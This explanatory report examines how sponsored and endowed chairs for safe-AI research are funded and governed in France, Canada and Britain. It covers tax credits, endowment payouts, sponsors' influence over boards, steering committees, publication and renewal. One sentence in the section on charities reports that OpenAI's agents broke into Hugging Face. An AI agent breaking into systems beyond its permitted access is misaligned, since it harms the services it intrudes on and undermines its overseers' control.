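In the matched chair, ANR adds €600,000 to the company's €600,000, so the company gets a €1.2 million programme and can negotiate rights over the results. The company normally deducts its payment as a business expense, which saves €150,000 at a 25% tax rate and leaves a net cost of €450,000.

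France's general research tax credit, the *crédit d'impôt recherche*, could reduce this further. It is worth 30% of eligible spending for all but the largest research budgets. If the whole payment qualifies, the company saves another €180,000.

| | Gift | Matched chair, no research credit | Matched chair, 30% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | €600,000 | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Company's tax saving | €360,000 | €150,000 | €330,000 |
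| Company's net cost | €240,000 | €450,000 | €270,000 |
| Net cost per euro of research | €0.40 | €0.38 | €0.23 |
| Paid by the state | 60% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

The gift costs the company the least overall, but the matched chair buys slightly more research per euro even without the credit, and far more with it. For a company already above the €2 million threshold, the gift would cost €360,000, more than a matched chair with the credit.

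The last column is a best case, because the general credit covers research that a company contracts out, and a tax inspector might not count every payment to a jointly run chair as contracted research. A separate credit for collaborative research offered 40% to large companies and 50% to smaller ones, which would have cut a large company's cost to €210,000. The law that created it covered contracts signed from 2022 to the end of 2025. A company that signs in 2026 should budget for the general credit unless an extension covers its contract.

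A gift is also more certain. The company can sign when it likes, whereas applications to ANR need a detailed scientific case and about four in ten fail. In 2025, applicants had to submit by March, heard the results in July and could start in September at the earliest. A sponsor that wants a quick answer to a narrow problem would probably do better with an ordinary research contract than with either kind of chair.

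### Canada and Britain

Canada had a very similar programme. Its science and engineering research council, NSERC, matched company cash for Industrial Research Chairs, usually for five years at a time. The council has since closed the programme to new applicants and now supports work with companies mainly through its Alliance grants, which fund projects rather than named chairs.

In Britain, the Royal Academy of Engineering awards research chairs and senior fellowships that it funds jointly with companies, also for five years. The scheme was still taking applications in the mid-2020s. Each award mainly supports one academic's post and time, while an ANR chair pays for a whole team.

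### The argument over matching

The best reason to match company money is that someone other than the sponsor can reject a project. A company can make a gift with only the university's agreement, but to get ANR's money it has to get its project past outside experts, who can point out that the method is weak or the problem already solved. The agency also sets conditions that a university in need of money might hesitate to demand, such as open archives and a data plan.

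Matching also makes companies show that they care about the question. A sponsor that pays €600,000 in cash is unlikely to choose a problem that exists only in research papers. This is valuable for safe AI because engineers at a power company know which sensor failures happen in practice, while researchers in a laboratory would have to guess.

The objection, as with gifts, is that the company steers public money as well as its own. To make French business more competitive, ANR funds subjects that the host institution and the companies define together. In the example above, the sponsor pays 23% to 38% of the cost after tax. The project would not exist without the sponsor's agreement, although the sponsor does not control it. Reviewers can reject what a company proposes, but every project they fund must address a question that some company wants to pay for.

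This biases what gets studied, even if every project is excellent. A car manufacturer might gladly co-fund a method that helps its cameras work in snow, but it has much less reason to fund a study of whether drivers pay less attention once they trust those cameras. Both projects concern safety, and the second could matter more to other people on the road.

Industrial chairs are only a small part of public research. In 2024, ANR spent €7.5 million on them and €73.1 million on its collaborative projects with companies. All its funding for projects with or for companies came to 22% of that year's programme budget, leaving most of the agency's money available for questions without a sponsor. This is a good defence of the programme as it stands, but it would be weaker if governments made company money a condition for a larger share of research grants.

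It is harder to tell whether the public money produces research that would not have happened anyway. Safran, Airbus and Schneider Electric have large research budgets and might have paid for the whole project themselves, in which case matching has mainly saved them money. The public has gained something if the companies would otherwise have paid for only half of it, or kept the work in-house and unpublished.

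The number of chairs and the amount of company cash don't show what the companies would have done without a grant. ANR reports that at least 60% of the joint laboratories in a related programme, LabCom, continued after ANR's funding ended, and that 65% contributed to innovation at the partner company. These figures are encouraging, but they have the same limitation. A comparison with rejected applicants would be more informative, but the chairs programme has only about five rejections a year, so collecting enough cases would take a long time.

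For research on safe AI, the order of decisions probably matters more than the share each side pays. If a jury selects the questions before companies join, as in Toulouse, public money can fund subjects that no company sponsors. If company money comes first, as in Grenoble, the chair is more likely to have a user for its results, but the questions are narrowed before any reviewer sees them.

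## Endowed chairs and money from AI developers and charities

When a fixed-term chair ends, its holder needs a new sponsor. An endowed chair is paid for by investment income, so it continues even if the donor loses interest. Google's gift to the University of Toronto endowed a chair. Lloyd's Register Foundation's grant to York and Nvidia's pledge of computing time to British researchers will both run out. Charities that fund AI safety may also come to depend on the share prices of AI companies.

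### How an endowment pays for a professor

The University of Toronto invests its endowed gifts in a single pool. Each gift buys units in the pool at the current price. A unit was worth C$286.49 at the end of April 2024 (University of Toronto, 2024).

Once a year the university pays out a set amount on each unit. The interim chief financial officer, Lennon (2026), in *Endowment Payout Planning for Fiscal 2026*, projected C$11.06 per unit, of which C$0.72 goes to the university's fundraising work. For a gift of C$10 million at the April 2024 price, the chair's income is:

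- units = C$10,000,000 ÷ C$286.49 ≈ 34,900
- payout per unit = C$11.06 − C$0.72 = C$10.34
- yearly income = 34,900 × C$10.34 ≈ C$361,000

The income from a gift depends partly on the pool's unit price when the money is paid in. The pool earned 12.7% between May 2025 and January 2026, so C$10 million paid in at the start of 2026 would probably have bought fewer units than in May 2025 and produced somewhat less income.

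The full C$11.06 is 4.0% of a unit's average value over five years. Toronto aims to earn 4% a year on top of inflation, which would let it keep paying at that rate. If inflation is 2% and the pool earns 6%, C$10 million grows to C$10.6 million, the university pays out C$400,000 including the levy, and the remaining C$10.2 million buys as much as the original gift did. If the pool earns less than its target for many years, the chair's endowment slowly loses buying power.

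The five-year average protects the holder from sudden falls in the market. If a unit keeps the same value for four years and then loses 20%, the average drops by only 4%. Under its policy, the university can spend between 3% and 5% of the average, and it raised the 2026 payout by 4.0% to cover higher costs. Other Canadian institutions spend about as much, averaging 3.9% in fiscal 2025, according to NACUBO (2026), the American association of university finance officers.

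An endowed chair is permanent, but it has less to spend each year than a fixed-term chair funded by the same gift. A university that spent C$10 million over five years would have C$2 million a year, more than five times what the endowment provides. Ignoring growth, the endowment would take almost 28 years to pay out as much as the original gift, although the university would still have the capital at the end. A company that wants a team of doctoral students working on its sensors next year would get much more from a fixed-term chair.

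What the donor gives up is the power to let the post lapse. A fixed-term sponsor that dislikes a chair's results can simply decline to renew, without giving a reason. Once an endowment is fully paid, the donor can refuse only to give more. (The two forms can follow one another. Under the University of Toronto's *Endowed Chairs, Professorships, Distinguished Scholars, and Program Initiatives*, a limited-term chair can become an endowed one once the money is there.)

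### Google and the Hinton Chair

In early December 2025 the University of Toronto announced a chair named after Geoffrey Hinton, with C$10 million from Google and C$10 million of its own. Hinton developed many of the ideas behind modern neural networks at Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He also worked for Google for about ten years from 2013. BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair* reports that the announcement was made at an event in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large AI conference. CP24's *University of Toronto to create AI role* (2025) reported it on 4 December.

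The chair named after Hinton is in AI generally, not in AI safety. The name could mislead because Hinton has spent recent years warning that AI could do disastrous harm. The chair's stated purpose is to recruit and keep an internationally known AI researcher, train students, and encourage start-ups and uses of AI in medicine, engineering, science and the humanities. It is the first of the planned Third-Century Chairs, which the university hopes will attract scholars from around the world as its 200th anniversary approaches.

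The donor and the university describe the research differently. Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto* promises "curiosity-driven, fundamental research" and does not mention safety. U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* emphasizes practical results such as faster diagnoses, safer transport and better use of natural resources. Both descriptions are broad enough that the chairholder could work entirely on safety or not at all.

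Neither announcement includes the gift agreement. The University of Toronto says that the C$20 million will provide "substantial endowed support" for the researcher and additional funds for research, but does not say how it will divide the money between the two. The split makes a large difference to the chair holder, as these examples at the April 2024 unit price show.

| Amount endowed | Yearly income for the chair | Left to spend directly |
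|---|---|---|
| C$10 million | C$361,000 | C$10 million |
| C$15 million | C$541,000 | C$5 million |
| C$18 million | C$650,000 | C$2 million |

The post pays more than C$200,000 a year. In the first case, salary alone could take more than half of the endowment income, though the holder would also have C$10 million to spend on research. The endowment may not have to cover the whole salary. The University of Toronto tells donors that endowment income pays only part of the salary for professorships, which are a slightly different kind of named post.

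Google's payment schedule is also unknown. Paying in instalments would give Google some influence over the chair until the last payment, because it could withhold the rest, whereas a single upfront payment would leave it nothing to withhold.

Under the University of Toronto's *Guidelines for the Selection and Approval of Named Chair Appointments*, a donor may meet candidates informally but may not vote on the selection committee, choose the chairholder or veto a candidate. Google could still make its preferences known at such a meeting. But if the committee ignores them, Google has no say over whether the chair continues, unlike the sponsor of a French chair.

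The university was still looking for a holder in late August 2026 and has announced no appointment since. Its job advertisement, *Associate Professor/Professor* (University of Toronto, 2026), gives an expected start date of 1 July 2027, about 19 months after the announcement. The department of computer science began reviewing applications on 6 August 2026 and will accept them until it fills the post. It wants an established AI researcher and does not specify a subfield. The new hire joins the tenure stream and is then eligible for the chair for the usual five-year term, which is renewable after a favourable review.

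A holder who lost the chair at a review could therefore stay on as a professor, and the university would make the decision. That is good protection for someone who publishes an unwelcome result about a Google product, but it is incomplete because the advertisement also requires the holder to maintain an "externally funded research program". Even with a secure post, the holder may want Google's money for the next project. Google has funded AI research at Toronto before, and the company and the university are both founding partners of the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation in the city.

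### A certification company's owner at York

Since 2017, Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, has funded research at the University of York on how to show that robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems are safe enough to use. The foundation owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical standards.

The published sums are confusing. In 2017 the University of York announced a £12 million programme led by John McDermid, a specialist in software safety. The £12 million included university money, according to the university's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives a figure of £10 million. The programme then became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which York launched as another £10 million partnership.

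These figures clearly overlap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* is the best guide to what the foundation itself has given. It puts the grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, or roughly £1.2 million a year. This is a long commitment by the standards of industrial chairs, but York will need a renewal or another funder when it ends.

In 2019 York's programme awarded more than £1.2 million of its funding to five research teams around the world, in fields such as driving, social care and manufacturing, according to the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019). The centre now concentrates on checking systems after deployment, how autonomous systems affect people, and governance. It publishes its guidance for free.

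Simon Burton holds York's Chair of Systems Safety and is also business director of the centre, according to the AI Standards Hub. His biography there lists no sponsor for the chair, and his role at the centre does not prove that the foundation pays for it.

The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* calls the centre "neutral, independent, and trusted" and describes the foundation as an independent global charity. It doesn't mention the company, Lloyd's Register. The omission matters because Lloyd's Register certifies ships and has an obvious interest in methods for certifying ships without crews. When the programme began, the foundation's chief executive told Seatrade Maritime that the uptake of autonomous systems in the sectors it serves would depend on safety assurance and regulation. If York's methods become the accepted way to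 show that an autonomous ship is safe, Lloyd's Register gains a new service to sell.

A ship certifier's interest is less worrying than a manufacturer's. A company that builds an autonomous ship wants to hear that the ship is safe, while a certifier gains when regulators demand more evidence, so it has little reason to want lax rules. However, it might not welcome a finding that nobody can certify a certain kind of system, and it may favour long and costly assessments over simpler safeguards, such as keeping the ship away from busy ports.

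Free publication reduces the advantage to Lloyd's Register, since its competitors can use the same guidance. One competitor, the Norwegian ship certifier DNV, also helps pay for the research. It works with the York centre on maritime autonomy, and the project supports two doctoral students, according to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*. If both companies sell certification based on York's methods, neither can easily keep those methods to itself. But both benefit from having more to certify, so adding DNV does not make the funding neutral on how much certification is needed.

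The centre has other backers, so it depends less on any single one. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, supports a doctoral programme on the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working life, which had 12 students in its first intake. Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, and his wife Joan gave £2 million for scholarships. Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at York, has received grants worth more than £25 million in total from public bodies, the foundation and Microsoft Research. If the foundation withdrew in 2028, the centre would lose a large part of its income, but many of the university's safety researchers could continue their work.

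### Computing time from Nvidia

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. That is $50 million a year, more than twenty times the average yearly value of the foundation's grant to York.

Nvidia has not said who will decide which researchers get the computing time, and its press release does not explain how to apply. The release promises most of the time to the wider British research community and a share to BOLD, an Oxford-led laboratory that studies AI systems that keep learning; SOFAIR, a laboratory led by University College London that works on open-source AI; and Imperial College London. Nvidia has yet to settle the commercial terms, the technical design and the choice of cloud providers. A week later,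 Imperial had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper.

The amount of computing in the gift is also uncertain, because Nvidia has given a dollar value but no number of chips or hours. If a cloud provider charges $2.50 an hour for one advanced chip, a year's allowance of $50 million buys 20 million hours, enough to keep about 2,300 chips running day and night. At $5 an hour, it buys half as many hours.

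Nvidia will pay for access through British cloud companies in its partner network. Part of the donation could return to Nvidia as orders for chips, so the gift may cost it less than $250 million, though the computing time is just as useful to researchers.

Donated hardware can tie a laboratory to its sponsor more closely than donated cash. If a cash sponsor leaves, another sponsor's money can pay the same student to do the same work. A team that has written its software for one maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest much of it before using another's. The team may also be unable to repeat its largest experiments, which matters in safety research because others need to check the results.

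Computing time also influences which questions researchers study, because it cannot be used to pay salaries. A team with a large computing allowance and little cash will tend to run big tests, such as simulating a company network with thousands of agents. Nvidia's gift would help much less with mathematical proofs like those of the certification chair in Toulouse, or with interviews with plant operators about when they override an alarm.

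The research may be about the donor's own products. Nvidia expects some of the work to use OpenShell, its software for running agents securely, and Sentry, one of its reference designs. A study that found a way for an agent to escape from OpenShell would help every company that runs it but embarrass Nvidia. The company intends the findings to inform safeguards across the industry, but its press release contains nothing about the right to publish.

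Even if they turned down the gift, British researchers would still depend on Nvidia's products, as most of the industry does. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, also uses Nvidia chips. But researchers who accept free time on the chips depend on the company's goodwill as well, and they will need to find $50 million a year when the pledge ends.

### Charities and the origin of their money

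Charitable money seems to avoid the problem of a sponsor's commercial interest, because a foundation has no product to defend. Hinton now warns about the dangers of AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has made a gift for his own work on AI safety. Google's money supports a chair named after Hinton, but its holder need not study safety.

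However, charitable funding for AI safety increasingly comes from the AI industry. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker closely linked to Good Ventures, funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

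Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. This depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which would let founders, employees and early investors sell their shares. The figure comes from a model, not from donors' pledges, and covers philanthropy of every kind. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, let alone to universities.

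Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what investors think those companies are worth. This worry is reasonable but easy to overstate. A company that sponsors a chair can decline to renew the funding after reading a critical paper. A foundation that holds the company's shares doesn't take orders from the company, and no single safety paper is likely to move the share price much.

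The larger danger is that funders all lose money at once. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in one AI company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $50 million. If the shares lose 60% of their value, it can give only $20 million, and other foundations with AI money will be cutting their grants at the same time. Companies under financial pressure might also cut their own safety work when outside researchers have the least money to check on them.

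A foundation can avoid most of this by selling the shares and investing in many industries. The University of Toronto similarly pools Google's contribution to the Hinton Chair with its other endowed gifts, so a fall in Google's shares alone should make little difference to the chairholder's income. Even after a foundation sells its shares, its donors may still have friends at an AI company where they spent years. That background could make them more alert to the risks of advanced AI or more trusting of the people who build it, and either is likely to affect which research they choose to support.

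### Which money leaves the sponsor with a hold

A sponsor's continuing influence over a laboratory depends mostly on how much the laboratory would lose if the sponsor left. Toronto would lose almost nothing, provided that Google has paid in full. York would lose about £1.2 million a year after 2028. The British laboratories would lose access to machines worth $50 million a year, and perhaps the ability to rerun their own experiments. Nvidia has the most influence of these sponsors, especially as it still controls the allocation itself.

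Under a fixed-term grant, the sponsor's influence over the chair holder is weakest just after the agreement is signed and grows as the grant nears its end. In the final year, the holder may be applying for renewal while preparing to publish a result unfavorable to the sponsor. Even if the sponsor makes no threat, the holder can see that the result might affect the renewal.

A charity that has sold its AI shares has the same power over funding renewal as a company, but it has much less to gain by using that power to protect a product. Developers have also given money in other ways, such as OpenAI's payment into a pooled research fund and Facebook's gift to a university in Munich.

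Using endowments to end sponsors' influence everywhere would take a great deal of capital. After the fundraising levy, Toronto spends about 3.7% of an endowment's average value each year. At that rate, York would need about £32 million to replace the foundation's yearly support permanently, more than twice the whole grant so far. Replacing Nvidia's $50 million a year would take over $1.3 billion. Endowments can protect a few senior researchers, but their students, engineers and machines will probably still depend on funding that someone has to renew.

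## Who decides: boards, committees and agreements

Up to three bodies make decisions about a French chair funded by gifts: the university's board, the board of its foundation and the chair's own steering committee. A sponsor can have a seat on the foundation's board and normally has one on the steering committee. The steering committee has the fewest formal powers, but it chooses the projects, so it probably affects the research most.

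### Choosing a subject and signing the agreement

Either the university or the company can propose a subject, and the two often know each other already. According to UTC, the team at Compiègne had worked with Sopra Steria on AI for property, human resources and banking well before the chair on safe AI. Destercke wants the chair to study "scientifically relevant themes while meeting industrial needs". After such a long collaboration, the team knows what the company wants, so the company hardly needs to impose a subject.

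Universities differ in how much they let a sponsor shape a chair's programme. École polytechnique writes the programme together with the patron. Its *Une Chaire* places chairs where scientific knowledge meets industrial and social questions, and makes their projects subject to the school's charter on relations with companies. The patronage charter of the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris, denies patrons any right of "review or intervention" over the content of research or teaching programmes (Collège de France, 2026). Both institutions take gifts under the same tax rules, so the law leaves this choice to them.

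A patron of the Collège can still choose which project to support. If the Collège later needs to spend the money on something else, it promises to ask for the patron's agreement first. Even under the strictest rules, a company therefore keeps some influence over changes in how its money is used.

The university can normally block an agreement by refusing to sign it. The president of a university foundation can approve spending but can sign contracts only if the head of the university has delegated that power, and the head can withdraw the delegation at any time. Without it, the head of the university must sign for the legal terms and the foundation's president for the financial terms, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche. A partnership foundation can sign for itself, so the university has to rely on its seats on the board. The Collège de France avoids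 this problem by signing every patronage agreement that its foundation makes.

The Collège can also refuse a gift if it has doubts about the origin of the money or the patron's business, or if the gift could create a conflict of interest. Its head, the president of its foundation or a majority of its Assembly can refer a difficult case to an advisory committee, which the charter makes optional. No company may be both patron and supplier on the same project. If the Collège had a chair on safe AI, a cloud provider could not both donate computing time to the chair and sell it more.

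### Seats on the foundation's board

The rules depend on the type of foundation. The table gives the law as of June 2025 for university foundations, and follows the *Guide des fondations partenariales* (2019) from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation for partnership foundations.

| | University foundation | Partnership foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the board | 12 to 18 | set by the statutes |
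| Founders | at most a third, not counting the university | at most two-thirds, counting the university and the founders' staff |
| Outside experts | required, no minimum given | at least a third, chosen by the founders |
| Donors | optional group | no separate group |
| Rector | attends without a vote | no right to attend |
| Who may chair | any member except the university's president | any member, as the statutes provide |

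In a university foundation with 18 board seats, the founders can have at most six. The university's representatives form a separate group. Outside experts may not work for the university or a founder, so a founding company can't gain extra seats by nominating its own engineers as experts.

But the limit covers only founders. A company that gives money later can sit in the donors' group, though the statutes might require a minimum gift or gifts in two consecutive years. The ministry's guide gives no limit for that group, so companies could hold more than a third of the seats in total if the university's board first approved statutes that allowed it.

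Official guides disagree about whether the university must have a majority in a partnership foundation. *Le guide des bonnes pratiques en matière de fondations partenariales et universitaires*, published in 2010 by the conference of university presidents (CPU), lists a majority for the university as compulsory. The ministry's 2019 guide mentions only that the statutes may provide for one. Because the ministry's guide is newer and the ministry is responsible for the rules, it is safer to check a foundation's statutes than to assume that its university is in control.

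On a board of 15, the founders and their staff can hold up to ten seats, outside experts hold at least five, and a majority is eight. If the university holds eight of the founders' ten seats, it can outvote everyone else. If it splits the ten equally with a company, the experts, whom the two choose together, decide the vote when the university and the company disagree.

Adding a founder can upset this balance. The university is the only original founder of Fondation Panthéon-Assas, and the foundation's board decides whether to admit another. A new founder means new statutes, so the rector has to authorise the change. Fondation Partenariale Polytech's *Statuts* (2025) record the approvals for admitting the University of Burgundy: votes by the board of each founding university, two authorisations from the rector, and a vote by the foundation's own board in June 2023.

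Founding companies have less influence in a foundation of recognised public utility, the type that Paris-Saclay uses. The finance ministry's inspectorate, IGF (2018), notes that the founders are a minority on the board of such a foundation and that the state has a representative.

A university that keeps companies off the board may lose their money. The ministry warns that private founders may leave if they have few seats and there is no donors' group. For the 2010 guide, KPMG consultants studied ten foundations created by universities. On average, companies had provided 53% of the capital or programme budget and universities 28%. Some companies had no interest in governance, but others could not imagine contributing without taking part in decisions. Board members at three of the universities worried about that. The study is old, its sample is small, and most of the foundations had existed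 for only about a year.

Boards also need a way to remove a member who has a conflict of interest. A French foundation of recognised public utility tried to end such a conflict by changing its statutes, which cut short some members' terms. In 2011 France's highest civil court treated this as a disguised dismissal. A foundation therefore has to put a dismissal procedure in its statutes and follow it, or it may have to keep the member until the term ends.

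### The Compiègne foundation

Compiègne has used both types of foundation. CPU lists Compiègne's foundation for innovation as a university foundation created in October 2008. The current partnership foundation dates from the end of 2018, with support from the building materials group Saint-Gobain, the university and its alumni association. UTC also describes Sopra Steria, the sponsor of the chair on safe AI, as a founder.

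Patrick Dupin, then Saint-Gobain's deputy general manager, was chairman of the foundation's board when the university presented the new chair. He described his role as supporting the foundation's team and keeping it to its objectives, which include innovation projects, student enterprise and help for deserving students. He also made sure that "the founders, UTC, and our industrial partners are perfectly aligned".

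It was not unusual for a company executive to hold this post. The university presidents' guide recommends appointing one, because executives know what other companies expect and have contacts who might give money.

The chairman's formal powers are fairly limited. Under the general rules for partnership foundations, he represents the foundation in court and in its dealings with others, and he asks the rector to authorise changes to the statutes. The statutes can give him a casting vote when the board is tied, but not in a secret ballot. If the university has a majority and its members vote together, it can outvote him. A chairman from a company is more likely to have influence through his contacts and his choice of what to discuss, and with whom, before a meeting.

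Saint-Gobain did not sponsor the chair on safe AI, so Dupin had less at stake in its results than someone from Sopra Steria would have had. His aim of keeping everyone aligned suits a foundation that promotes innovation and student enterprise. It suits safety research less well when a test shows that an industrial partner's system fails, because the researchers will want to publish the result and the company may not.

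### Appointing the holder and the team

Patrons of the Collège de France have no say in its choice of professors or researchers, and Toronto does not let donors vote on a chair holder. At Compiègne, the choice of holder was hardly in question because Destercke already led the research team. In such cases, a company in effect chooses the holder by deciding which team to approach.

Companies can have more say over who works for the chair. When a university foundation hires someone on contract, its management council (the board in the table) decides that it needs the post, sets the profile and pay, organises the selection and picks the candidate. Company representatives on the council can take part in all of this, unless the council has delegated the task to the foundation's president. The university's board can object within two months.

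### One or two meetings a year

CY Fondation, at the university in Cergy, north-west of Paris, describes a steering committee that meets once or twice a year to decide a chair's direction and projects. Between meetings, the head of the chair coordinates the research and teaching. This description dates from about 2014, when the foundation had four chairs, in fields such as civil engineering and business law, and none on AI.

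The committee of a five-year chair on this model meets five to ten times. A French doctorate normally takes three years, so a student must start by the end of the chair's second year to finish within its term. The committee may therefore settle most of the doctoral research in its first two to four meetings, before the chair has produced many results.

CY Fondation's definition gives no voting rules. If the committee decides by majority, the university, the foundation and the head of the chair can outvote a single sponsor. If it decides by consensus, the sponsor can veto any project.

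A sponsor can have a strong influence even without a veto. Suppose the committee has money for one doctorate, and the head of the chair brings two proposals:

- a better way to detect rare cracks in castings, for which the sponsor offers 200,000 labelled images and an engineer's time
- a study of whether plant operators stop checking parts once they trust the detector, for which the sponsor offers nothing

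The committee may well choose the crack detector because that project is more likely to succeed. The sponsor has claimed no rights over the results and nobody has broken a rule. The following year, the head of the chair may save time by bringing only proposals that the sponsor is likely to help with. No minutes would record that decision. (Whether this happens often is a matter for research on sponsors' effect on agendas.)

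Sometimes the sponsor's advice improves the choice, for example by stopping a student from spending three years on a fault that hardly ever occurs.

The Cergy definition assumes one sponsor, but the Bordeaux chair on trustworthy AI started with five. Five companies with different businesses will rarely all want the same project, so each has less power. But KEDGE's offer to sponsors includes a seat on the steering committee, and if each of five sponsors has a seat, together they may outnumber the academics.

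The higher boards do not examine the research this closely. In a university foundation, the management council votes on the programme of activities and the budget, and the university's board approves the budget and the accounts at least once a year. Only the university's board can release money the foundation has saved from earlier surpluses. A partnership foundation's board adopts its own budget and can set up committees to assist it. These powers can help stop an unlawful or extravagant plan, but a board that sees a budget line for three doctorates cannot easily tell that a fourth, less welcome proposal never reached the steering committee.

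### Review before publication and company data

The publication clauses are the best guide to whether the researchers are free to report bad news. An agreement may give the company a fixed period to read and comment on a manuscript, after which the team can publish even if the company objects. Or it may require the company's approval, which amounts to a veto.

Under a research contract, the company can ask to delay a paper for an ordinary reason, to file a patent first. Patrons cannot give this reason, because they are not allowed to own the results. A university that receives a gift may want to file its own patent, but then the university decides how long to wait.

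Even a short review can cause a long delay, because many AI researchers publish at annual conferences. If a 60-day review makes the team miss a deadline, the paper may have to wait until the following year or go to a less suitable conference. Meanwhile, factories may go on using the system with the fault the team found.

The Collège de France does not allow patrons a veto. Its charter also denies them any right to review or intervene in the method, analysis or publication of scientific results. The Collège attaches the charter to every patronage agreement, and each agreement must contain a clause on compliance with it, so an approval clause would contradict the rest of the agreement.

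However, the charter has no rules on confidential company data. An industrial chair on safe AI needs them because much of its material comes from the sponsor, and what the team can publish depends heavily on how the agreement defines "confidential". Suppose the team tests the sponsor's crack detector and finds that it misses 1% of cracks in daylight and 8% in low light. If only the images and the customers' names are confidential, the team can publish both figures. But if the definition includes any information about how the company's products perform, the finding itself is confidential, and the sponsor could block the paper even if the agreement gives it no right over publication.

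### The university's name and early termination

A company can also benefit from a chair without seeing any results, by using the university's name in its advertising. For a company that sells AI, the suggestion that a well-known laboratory vouches for the safety of its products could be worth more than a new method. The Collège requires patrons to get written approval before using its name or logo in their publicity.

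The Collège also limits publicity for patrons to 10% of a gift's value, or €15,000 for a gift of €150,000. This counts towards the overall limit of 25% on return benefits. The Collège's Assembly must approve any plan to name a room, programme or project after a patron, and the Collège can remove the name if the patron's integrity comes into question.

If a patron breaks the legal or ethical obligations in the charter, the Collège can end the agreement without compensation. It keeps the money it has received and cancels any remaining benefits. The charter gives patrons no equivalent right.

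This protection is weaker if the patron pays in instalments. If a company has promised €1 million in five equal payments and the Collège ends the agreement after the second, the Collège keeps €400,000 but gives up €600,000. A laboratory that has already hired staff for five years would find that difficult, so the Collège can end an agreement most easily when the patron has paid in full.

The founders of a partnership foundation must provide a bank guarantee for the money they have promised and cannot withdraw until they have paid it all. A founding company therefore cannot cancel its pledge in response to a paper it dislikes. These rules cover only the founders' commitments to the foundation's programme, so a sponsor that is only a donor can stop paying if its own agreement allows it.

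### Renewal

A sponsor can end its support without a majority on any board by declining to renew. The university can also decline to renew, but it must then find other money for the people and equipment the chair funded.

The Compiègne chair's first term should end in early 2027. Any doctoral student who started in 2025 will still have about a year left. The students who started when the chair opened will have finished, and their results will be one of the main ways a sponsor can judge whether the chair was worth the money.

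The prospect of renewal can affect decisions long before the final year. When the company's managers consider whether to continue, they will probably ask its representative on the steering committee, whom the head of the chair meets once or twice a year. The head therefore has a reason to keep the sponsor happy from the first meeting, even if the agreement contains every protection in the Collège's charter.

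The foundations can last much longer than their chairs. Until 2013, a partnership foundation had to have a fixed term, initially at least five years, after which each founder decided separately whether to continue. An amendment by the member of parliament Le Déaut (2013), *Amendement n° 574 (Rect)*, allowed foundations without a fixed term, which close only when the money runs out or all the founders leave. A permanent foundation can introduce the head of a chair to new sponsors, which makes the existing sponsor less important, but it does not have to fund the chair.

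### Which documents outsiders can read

Anyone can ask the prefecture for the statutes of a partnership foundation, or pay for a copy. A reader could find out this way how many seats Saint-Gobain has at Compiègne and whether the university has a majority, but not what Sopra Steria and the laboratory agreed about data or publication.

Agreements for individual chairs are harder to obtain. The French announcements of chairs on safe AI and Toronto's announcement of Google's gift name the sponsors and subjects but do not include the agreements. ANR receives a copy of the consortium agreement for each of its industrial chairs but does not publish it.

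The Collège de France is more open. Its website lists the companies and foundations that have given more than €50,000, and the Collège will give a copy of a patronage agreement to anyone who asks, after removing business secrets and private information. It provides these copies under the general French law on access to administrative documents, so a request to another public university might succeed too. It is less clear whether a request would succeed with a partnership foundation, which is legally a private body.

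The exception for business secrets could still hide the terms that readers most need to see. A company might well argue that disclosing the list of data it shares, or the definition of what is confidential, would help its competitors. If the university accepts that argument, the copy will show that the researchers are free to publish but not which findings they have agreed to keep secret.

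## What the laboratory and the company each do

Outsiders rarely see a chair's agreement, but they can read its thesis proposals, job advertisements and papers. For the chair on safe AI at Compiègne, these documents show fairly clearly who pays, who does the research, and whose data and vehicles the team uses. Much of what the team needs comes from organisations other than the sponsor.

### The chair at Compiègne

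UTC launched the five-year chair in early 2022. Its holder, Sébastien Destercke, leads the AI team at Heudiasyc, a computer science laboratory that UTC runs jointly with the CNRS. Sopra Steria is the only industrial partner. The academic partners are the CNRS and SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for AI in Paris.

The launch announcement gave no budget, but Destercke gives one in his project list on the Heudiasyc website. UTC's partnership foundation provides €840,000 and SCAI €50,000, together about €178,000 a year. He does not say how much of the foundation's share came from Sopra Steria.

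The company had already worked with him from 2018 to 2022 on a €250,000 project about robust machine learning for property management. Soundouss Messoudi wrote her doctoral thesis on the same application and defended it in December 2022, according to Heudiasyc (2024). She is now an assistant professor at UTC and helps supervise research for the chair. A company that pays for one project can therefore end up with more academics who know its problems.

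*Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2021), which Messoudi wrote with Destercke and Sylvain Rousseau, is part of this earlier work. It presents a method that gives guaranteed ranges for several predictions at once. The laboratory did the work in partnership with Sopra Steria, and the car park operator Q-Park, which is not the sponsor, then used the method to control several performance indicators together.

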